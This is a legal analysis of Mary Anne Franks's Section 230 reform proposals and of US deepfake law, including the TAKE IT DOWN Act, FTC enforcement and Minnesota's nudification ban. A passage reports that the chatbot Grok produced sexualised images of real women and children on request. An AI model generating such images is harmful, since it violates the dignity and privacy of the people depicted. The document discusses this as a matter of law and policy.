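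The proposal goes well beyond a return to distributor liability. Defamation is not protected speech, so a website would have to show that a post was lawful before it could claim immunity from a suit over it, and by then it would have little need for immunity. The revenue clause is even broader. Almost every large platform sells advertising beside users' posts, so on a plain reading it would lose the first part's protection for all those posts, even if no one had complained.

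Her 2024 version keeps the revenue clause but is milder in two respects. It uses the single word "speech", though she still expected services to demonstrate that the speech was protected. It also moves the indifference test into (c)(1), so a service that "exhibits deliberate indifference to harm caused by that speech" would lose its protection under (c)(1) but keep its protection for removals.

Franks answers that losing immunity is not the same as being liable, since a plaintiff must still prove a recognised legal wrong. Kosseff's contribution helps show how much speech would still not lead to liability. In August 2019 the New York Times ran a headline blaming Section 230 for hate speech online. It had to print a correction, because the First Amendment protects most hate speech and suits over it would fail even without Section 230. Franks recognises this, and distinguishes ugly opinions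 from threats and incitement, which the First Amendment does not protect. Her changes could help someone like Zeran but would do little about the racist posts that readers of the book might most want removed.

### Chander's case: a notice from a powerful man

Chander asks what would happen if a woman used a social network to accuse the film producer Harvey Weinstein of assault, and his lawyers wrote to the company to say the accusation was false. Under *Zeran*, the company could leave the post up and ignore the letter, but under distributor liability it would have to consider whether it had "reason to know" that the post was defamatory, even if the accusation were true.

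The accused man's denial proves nothing, and a court might well say so. But the company would have to pay lawyers to get that ruling, and it earns next to nothing from a single post. If it deletes the post, the woman will struggle to sue, because Franks would keep the protection for removals. Deleting the post is therefore much safer for the company under her scheme than keeping it. Chander concludes that notice-based liability would suppress marginalised speakers along with white supremacists, and he doubts that #MeToo could have grown under such a rule.

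Deliberate indifference is a better standard than notice here. A company that read the letter, looked into it and kept the post would not be indifferent. But it would already have lost its immunity under the revenue clause, and even without that clause it would have to investigate, which small services can't afford to do often.

Franks points out that newspapers and broadcasters publish controversial things without this immunity. Kosseff gives an example from his time as a young reporter, when he investigated a nonprofit that had abused a federal programme for disabled people. After its representatives made legal threats, his newspaper's owner had an expensive New York lawyer read the story before printing it. A newspaper can arrange a legal review for an investigation it has chosen to run, but no platform will do so for one stranger's post among millions.

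Franks's direct reply to Chander relies on victim-claiming, which doesn't answer his point. The imagined letter from Weinstein is itself an example of victim-claiming, since a powerful man complains in it that a woman has wronged him, and a notice rule would give his complaint legal force. The concept explains why people would send such letters, but it doesn't help a moderator tell them from honest ones. CCRI itself raised a similar worry in 2025 about false complaints under the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rule.

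*Fearless Speech* makes the problem more pressing for her. There Franks distinguishes fearless speech, whose speaker takes a risk by criticising the powerful, from reckless speech, whose speaker puts other people at risk. This distinction gives her a reason to value some speech more than other speech, which reciprocity could not do. A woman accusing a famous producer is a clear example of a fearless speaker. But the distinction is hard to use as a legal test, because a false accuser can look as brave as a true one when the accusation is first posted.

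Kosseff would have judges weigh the interests case by case, as they do in lawsuits against anonymous posters. The plaintiff in such a lawsuit needs a subpoena to learn the poster's name, and before enforcing one, courts generally weigh the strength of the claim against the poster's right to speak anonymously. Someone with a serious claim can get the name, but a company trying to frighten a critic should not. This approach treats Chander's accuser better than a notice rule does, because a judge looks at evidence before anything happens to her. It does less for Zeran, because the process is slow and expensive and a harmful post may stay up throughout.

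Distributor liability makes more sense for nonconsensual intimate imagery than for defamation. A moderator can see that a picture is intimate, and the harm does not depend on whether anyone is lying. Consent may still be in dispute, but removing a nude photograph by mistake usually harms the public less than removing a true accusation. Franks dislikes exceptions for particular harms because they give some victims priority over others and Congress would have to keep updating them. Still, an exception for intimate images seems easier to defend than her general redraft.

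### Section 230 in late 2026

Congress had not adopted her wording by the autumn of 2026. At a March hearing for the law's thirtieth anniversary, senators seemed sceptical of full repeal and more interested in narrower changes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026). Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, called the debate there "endlessly stuck in the mud". Another Senate hearing in May took up both reform and total repeal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing Uses Social Media Verdicts to Press the Case for KOSA*.

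The courts have moved faster. A Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google for harming a young woman's mental health, a verdict that Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* calls a landmark. Meta asked the judge to throw it out, arguing that Section 230 protected the company because the woman was addicted to other people's content. Plaintiffs in such cases mostly challenge a product's design, which lets them argue that Section 230 doesn't apply.

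On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued. A company that loses a Section 230 argument before a trial judge must now usually wait until the case is over to appeal. Masnick, who attacks the ruling in a post on Techdirt's *section 230* page, writes that more than 3,000 suits against social media companies can go ahead. He cites Kosseff, who says that the judges misread the history and that Congress added the words "No cause of action may be brought" to stop suits from starting.

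Franks told Congress in 2024 that a lawsuit can be worth having even if the plaintiff loses, because both sides must hand over evidence that the public would otherwise never see. The Ninth Circuit has since made such disclosure more likely without new legislation. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns of the drawback Chander predicted, that services with less money than Meta will take down users' speech to avoid paying for long cases they would eventually win.

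Other courts are divided over related questions. In late July, a ruling in *CCIA v. Paxton* blocked a Texas law that would have made platforms monitor and filter content. Judge James Ho dissented, and Calvert (2026), in *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred*, says his dissent would undermine Section 230. The Supreme Court declined to decide how far Section 230 immunity extends in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023. Meta gave it another chance in August 2026 by asking it to review a Nevada decision that let the state's attorney general pursue claims about addictive design (MediaPost, *Meta To SCOTUS*, 2026).

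## How the argument applies to deepfakes

A deepfake uses machine learning to make a real person seem to say or do something they did not. The best-known early examples put the faces of famous women into pornographic videos. In the short essay *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, Franks and Ari Ezra Waldman (2019) argue that deepfakes expose three "delusions" behind the view that the law should mostly tolerate harmful speech: that truth wins in an open marketplace of ideas, that the best answer to harmful speech is more speech, and that restrictions on speech end up silencing minorities and dissidents.

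The essay does not cite *The Cult of the Constitution*, published the same year, but Franks reasons the same way in both. She argues that a government that leaves abuse alone sides with the abuser, and that speech is lost when the abuser's targets are silenced. The essay also calls "kneejerk resistance to regulation" inherently conservative, even when it comes from progressives, and the book makes a similar complaint about liberals.

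### The answers to the three claims

Franks and Waldman answer the marketplace claim by arguing that a deepfake is deliberately deceptive, so letting it circulate cannot help anyone find the truth. They add that falsehoods commonly drown out true speech and that attempts to correct them often backfire.

They say that some falsehoods are "effectively unanswerable" through counterspeech. A woman can announce that a video is fake, but people have still watched what looks like her having sex. They compare this to publishing someone's home address or revealing their sexual orientation, because better ideas can't defeat those disclosures either. The Supreme Court has been more optimistic about answering lies in general. When it struck down a law against false claims to military medals in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the lead opinion said that "the remedy for speech that is false is speech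 that is true."

Franks and Waldman concede much of the history behind the third claim, from the Sedition Act of 1798 to schools that silenced gay students, but deny that it rules out a well-drafted law. They say the same reasoning would rule out criminalising rape, because the criminal law has a long record of subjugating women. They add that majorities already use an unregulated internet to harass minorities into silence, so leaving it unregulated also favours the strong.

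The comparison with rape is a good reply to anyone who objects to all such laws, but it doesn't help a legislator tell a good law from a bad one. Franks faced that problem herself six years later.

The essay's figures on victims are also indirect evidence about deepfakes, since they come from studies of revenge porn generally. Franks and Waldman had little more than news reports on deepfakes themselves. In one count of a revenge porn site, 378 of 396 posts showed women, and a 2016 survey found that lesbian, gay and bisexual people were more than seven times as likely as heterosexuals to have faced threats of exposure. Later evidence on deepfakes supports the pattern for women. *Undressed by Algorithm*, an article in The Politic, a Yale student magazine, describes a survey of American schools in which students who had seen sexual deepfakes were significantly more likely to say that they showed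 a female.

### Do corrections backfire?

The essay's main psychological evidence is the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as truer after encountering it more than once. Lisa Fazio and colleagues, whom Franks and Waldman cite, found in 2015 that knowledge does not protect people from it. Participants who knew what a kilt is still rated the statement that Scots wear saris as truer if they had seen it before.

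That finding about repetition has held up. On the separate question of whether a correction makes matters worse, the essay relies on older work, including a 2007 review by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues. The review described an experiment in which people who read a leaflet of myths and facts about flu vaccine began to remember some of the myths as facts after half an hour. Newer research is much more favorable to corrections. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 political topics with more than 10,000 people and found no correction that strengthened the false belief. In 2021 they reported that fact-checks in four countries reduced false beliefs, and that most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

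However, a 2020 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found that misinformation still influences people to some extent after they see it corrected. Most of this research used written claims, and the effect of a convincing video might be harder to undo.

So "often backfire" was too strong, but the weaker claim that a correction seldom undoes all the damage would have supported the essay's argument nearly as well. Franks and Waldman could also have cited better evidence about how lies spread. A 2018 study of about 126,000 stories on Twitter, by Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues, found that false ones spread faster and further than true ones.

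### Which deepfakes are unanswerable?

The argument about counterspeech is strongest for a sexual deepfake of a private person, where it hardly depends on psychology. Even if everyone who sees the picture knows it is fake, the victim's classmates or colleagues are still passing round a sexual image of her that she never agreed to, and a correction doesn't undo that harm. In the school survey, students, parents and teachers all said that fake and authentic images caused similarly serious harm. This supports Franks's argument about counterspeech, but it makes her reply to the marketplace claim irrelevant here, because that reply treats deception as the basic wrong.

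Political satire is at the other extreme. In early 2025, monitors at the Department of Housing and Urban Development showed a fake video of President Trump kissing Elon Musk's feet. Few viewers could have mistaken it for real, and it made a political point that the president's supporters could answer. Labeling the video as fake would have removed any remaining deception, but the same label on a sexual deepfake would leave most of the harm in place.

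A deceptive election video falls somewhere in between. A candidate has an audience and can usually deny the video, unless it appears too late for a response. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, during a legal silence on campaigning, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Minnesota has a law aimed at this problem. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces part of the text, which covers people who spread a deepfake within 90 days of an election without the depicted person's consent, if they know or reasonably should know that it is fake. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, refused to block the law while a challenge continues. A federal judge in California had blocked a broader law in 2024, partly because he thought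 counterspeech would damage political debate less than the law would.

Franks and Waldman also warn about political deepfakes, such as fake videos of racial minorities committing crimes. But ninety days is plenty of time to answer most lies, and their best argument supports a rule about sexual images much more strongly than one about elections.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress acted on the sexual images first. The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the law has two main parts: a criminal ban that took effect immediately, and a requirement, which began a year later, that websites and apps remove such images.

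The ban makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It covers both real photographs and "digital forgeries" that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic images. For images of adults, the prosecution must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and the ban does not cover matters of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor.

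The removal duty starts when the person in an image, or someone acting for them, submits a complaint that identifies the image and states in good faith that the person did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty.

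Franks had worked towards the Act's criminal provisions for more than a decade. In 2013 she drafted a model statute that, according to The Politic, served as a basis for the federal Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Unanimously Passes Cruz-Klobuchar Bill Stopping AI ‘Revenge Porn’* lists her organisation, CCRI, among the groups that had written to congressional leaders urging them to pass the bill, but Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* reports that CCRI later said it could not support it. When the House passed the bill, CCRI said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that the removal provision was "highly susceptible to misuse" and likely to be counterproductive for victims.

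CCRI's main objection was that nothing in the Act deters false complaints. According to NAAG, the national association of state attorneys general, CCRI compared the removal duty unfavourably with the much-criticised takedown system for copyright. Copyright law makes people liable for damages if they knowingly misrepresent that something infringes. The Act has no equivalent, and it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. In a coalition letter, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, raised the related objection that the duty would lead platforms to remove speech that was neither illegal nor intimate imagery.

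Franks gave her views on a Lawfare podcast just before the signing. *Digital Forgeries, Real Felonies* (DiResta, Franks and colleagues, 2025) discussed both halves of the Act. Franks thought the criminal provisions "pretty good" and better than most state laws, with one serious exception. The Act does not apply to a person who publishes an image in which he appears. Legislators presumably had selfies in mind, but the wording could also protect a man who films himself with a woman and posts the video. Franks told The Politic that she had repeatedly raised this with the sponsors, who kept promising to fix it and never did.

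Franks called the removal provision a "poison pill". She expected so many bad-faith complaints that the genuine ones would be lost among them, and she thought it was unconstitutionally broad. The provision lacks the exceptions in the criminal ban, so a vindictive stranger could use it against lawful pornography or a newsworthy photograph. She also read it as not covering deepfakes at all, because its key term comes from an older statute about real images. The FTC seems to disagree, since it sent its first warning letters to makers of fake images.

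Her other worry was that the FTC would enforce the Act. Trump had dismissed the agency's Democratic commissioners, and Franks doubted that it would act against X, whose owner, Musk, was then working for Trump. She also found it odd that the Act extended the FTC's authority to nonprofits, because she could not think of one among the worst distributors of these images. CCRI also warned of selective enforcement, according to a Verge article reposted on techyes.pages.dev. Trump did not ease these fears when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too", as Gizmodo reports.

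### A court's judgment or a 48-hour deadline

Franks opposes a removal duty, although she wants to hold platforms responsible for unlawful material once they know about it. On the podcast, she called arguments over how many hours a platform should have to remove material close to an exercise in futility, and said she preferred "real Section 230 reform."

Under distributor liability, a court considers what the company knew and how it responded, whereas under the Act a formally valid complaint triggers a fixed removal deadline whether or not it is true. A platform that takes three days to check a doubtful complaint has broken the law, even if it then deletes the picture. Franks's 2024 proposal based liability on deliberate indifference, which poorly describes a company that is still checking. She can therefore support liability based on fault, as assessed by a judge, and oppose a fixed deadline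 without contradicting herself.

But her argument about false complaints applies to both. Chander's imagined letter about a #MeToo accusation showed this for distributor liability. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology made the same objection to the Act on the podcast, and Franks largely agreed. If Franks thinks platforms will remove too much in response to complaints about nude pictures, she has more reason to expect it with complaints about defamation.

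Franks's distrust of the FTC is also hard to reconcile with the 2019 essay, in which she and Waldman dismissed the fear that powerful people would turn speech rules to their own use. By 2025 she was voicing that fear about a law whose criminal provisions she had championed. She can reply that the essay defended only well-crafted laws and that the provision the FTC enforces is badly crafted, which is a fair point about its missing safeguards. But a politicised agency could also abuse a well-crafted law, so the civil libertarians' worry about who enforces the rules was sounder than the essay allowed.

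Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made the best case for the removal duty. He said on the podcast that many victims do not want a court case and just want the picture gone. Section 230 reform would offer them a lawsuit, perhaps years long, over an image that can spread in an afternoon. A removal duty with a penalty for knowingly false complaints and a way to appeal would meet several of CCRI's objections and still get images removed quickly.

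### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints. The next day it sent warning letters to twelve companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Each violation can cost up to $53,088. According to the letter template, FTC staff had "reason to believe" the recipient was failing to comply, which is short of a formal finding. In late September the agency was still inviting reports in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and it does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act by then.

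These first targets are the kind of small, obscure sites that Franks had named as the worst offenders, and they don't look political. She had worried that talk of "big tech" would distract from such sites. It is much harder to tell whether platforms have been deleting lawful posts to be safe, because the Act does not require them to publish the complaints they receive.

Prosecutors have moved faster. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*. The next month, Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) relayed a report that federal prosecutors had found the law useful but that some of their cases raised serious questions.

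### Grok and the missing legal theory

By the time the removal duty began, the problem had changed, because users of X had found in the months before January 2026 that the chatbot Grok would edit a photograph of a woman to make her appear undressed. Musk, whose company xAI made Grok, blamed the users. The Politic gives an estimate of at least 1.8 million posts with sexualised images of women, and 23,000 such images of children, within two weeks of the scandal breaking.

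George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) quotes Franks telling The Verge in January that US law on the images was "pretty murky", partly because she couldn't tell whether the images, many of which showed women in bikinis, crossed the line into actual nudity. In the later interview with The Politic, which her law school listed in May, she was confident that a company loses the protection of Section 230 if it contributes to making the content, "which I think easily is what Grok was doing here". Waldman had similarly said in Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* (2026) that the immunity does not apply automatically when the company's own tool makes the picture.

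That seems right, and it means the Section 230 reforms Franks has spent years on matter much less for image generators than for ordinary websites. But someone still has to show that the company did something unlawful. Franks told The Politic that privacy explains why the law can protect a real photograph, but "when it comes to false information, we need a different theory." She suggested that the harm of a fabricated image is closer to defamation.

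Defamation fits badly, though, when everybody can see that the picture is fake, as they often could when Grok posted it under a woman's own photograph. The remaining injury is the one to dignity that the 2019 essay described. That injury is real, but the courts that upheld revenge porn laws relied heavily on privacy, so they have not settled whether dignity alone can justify restricting speech. In the same interview, Franks also argued that the threat of such images makes women post less and withdraw from public life. This is her older argument about silencing, and it is probably the better one for deepfakes because it doesn't require anyone to be deceived.

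### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota targeted the companies that make the tools. Its law, enacted on 7 May 2026 with only one legislator voting against it, lets the state attorney general seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows a user to nudify an image of a real person. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) said that a company is liable even if the person pictured consented, and even if the company did not know about the use or had tried to stop it, a standard known as strict liability.

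xAI sued on 27 July, days before the law took effect. Its case, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* summarises it, is that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers far too much. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) agrees, despite a low opinion of both Musk and the technology. The state's lawyers, in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, stress the "staggering" amount of child sexual abuse material that tools such as Grok produce.

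On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law because xAI had not shown immediate and irreparable harm. He did not decide the First Amendment question, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the passage in which he took the company's delay of nearly three months before suing as a sign that it did not really fear such harm. xAI appealed on the day of the ruling. By 2 October the Eighth Circuit had put the law on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

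Kosseff (2026) wrote in early November, in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, that the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a government can hold it liable. The obvious precedent is *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court threw out a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the law did not require him to know what was in it. The Court reasoned that a bookseller under such a rule would sell only what he had read. An AI company facing liability of $500,000 an image might likewise block every request that involves a body, including medical and artistic ones.

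Minnesota can reasonably reply that a bookseller passes on other people's work, while xAI makes the picture with its own system and could refuse to. This reply is much weaker when a company has built safeguards and a user gets around them, because the law still punishes the company.

It is also unclear whether the pictures count as anyone's speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a case about a teenager's suicide, said she was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech. If xAI is the speaker, it can assert First Amendment rights but has little claim to immunity under Section 230, which covers only content that others provide. In her remarks on Grok, Franks discusses Section 230 but does not say whether the First Amendment protects what an AI system generates, or whether a company should be liable for images it tried to prevent. The wording she gave Congress in 2024 would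 have withdrawn immunity for deliberate indifference, so a company with working safeguards could have kept it.

If the Eighth Circuit rules against Minnesota over state of mind, the legislature could easily fix the law by adding an exception for consent and requiring proof that a company knew people were using its tool this way or recklessly ignored it. xAI would find it hard to deny knowing about such use after January 2026.
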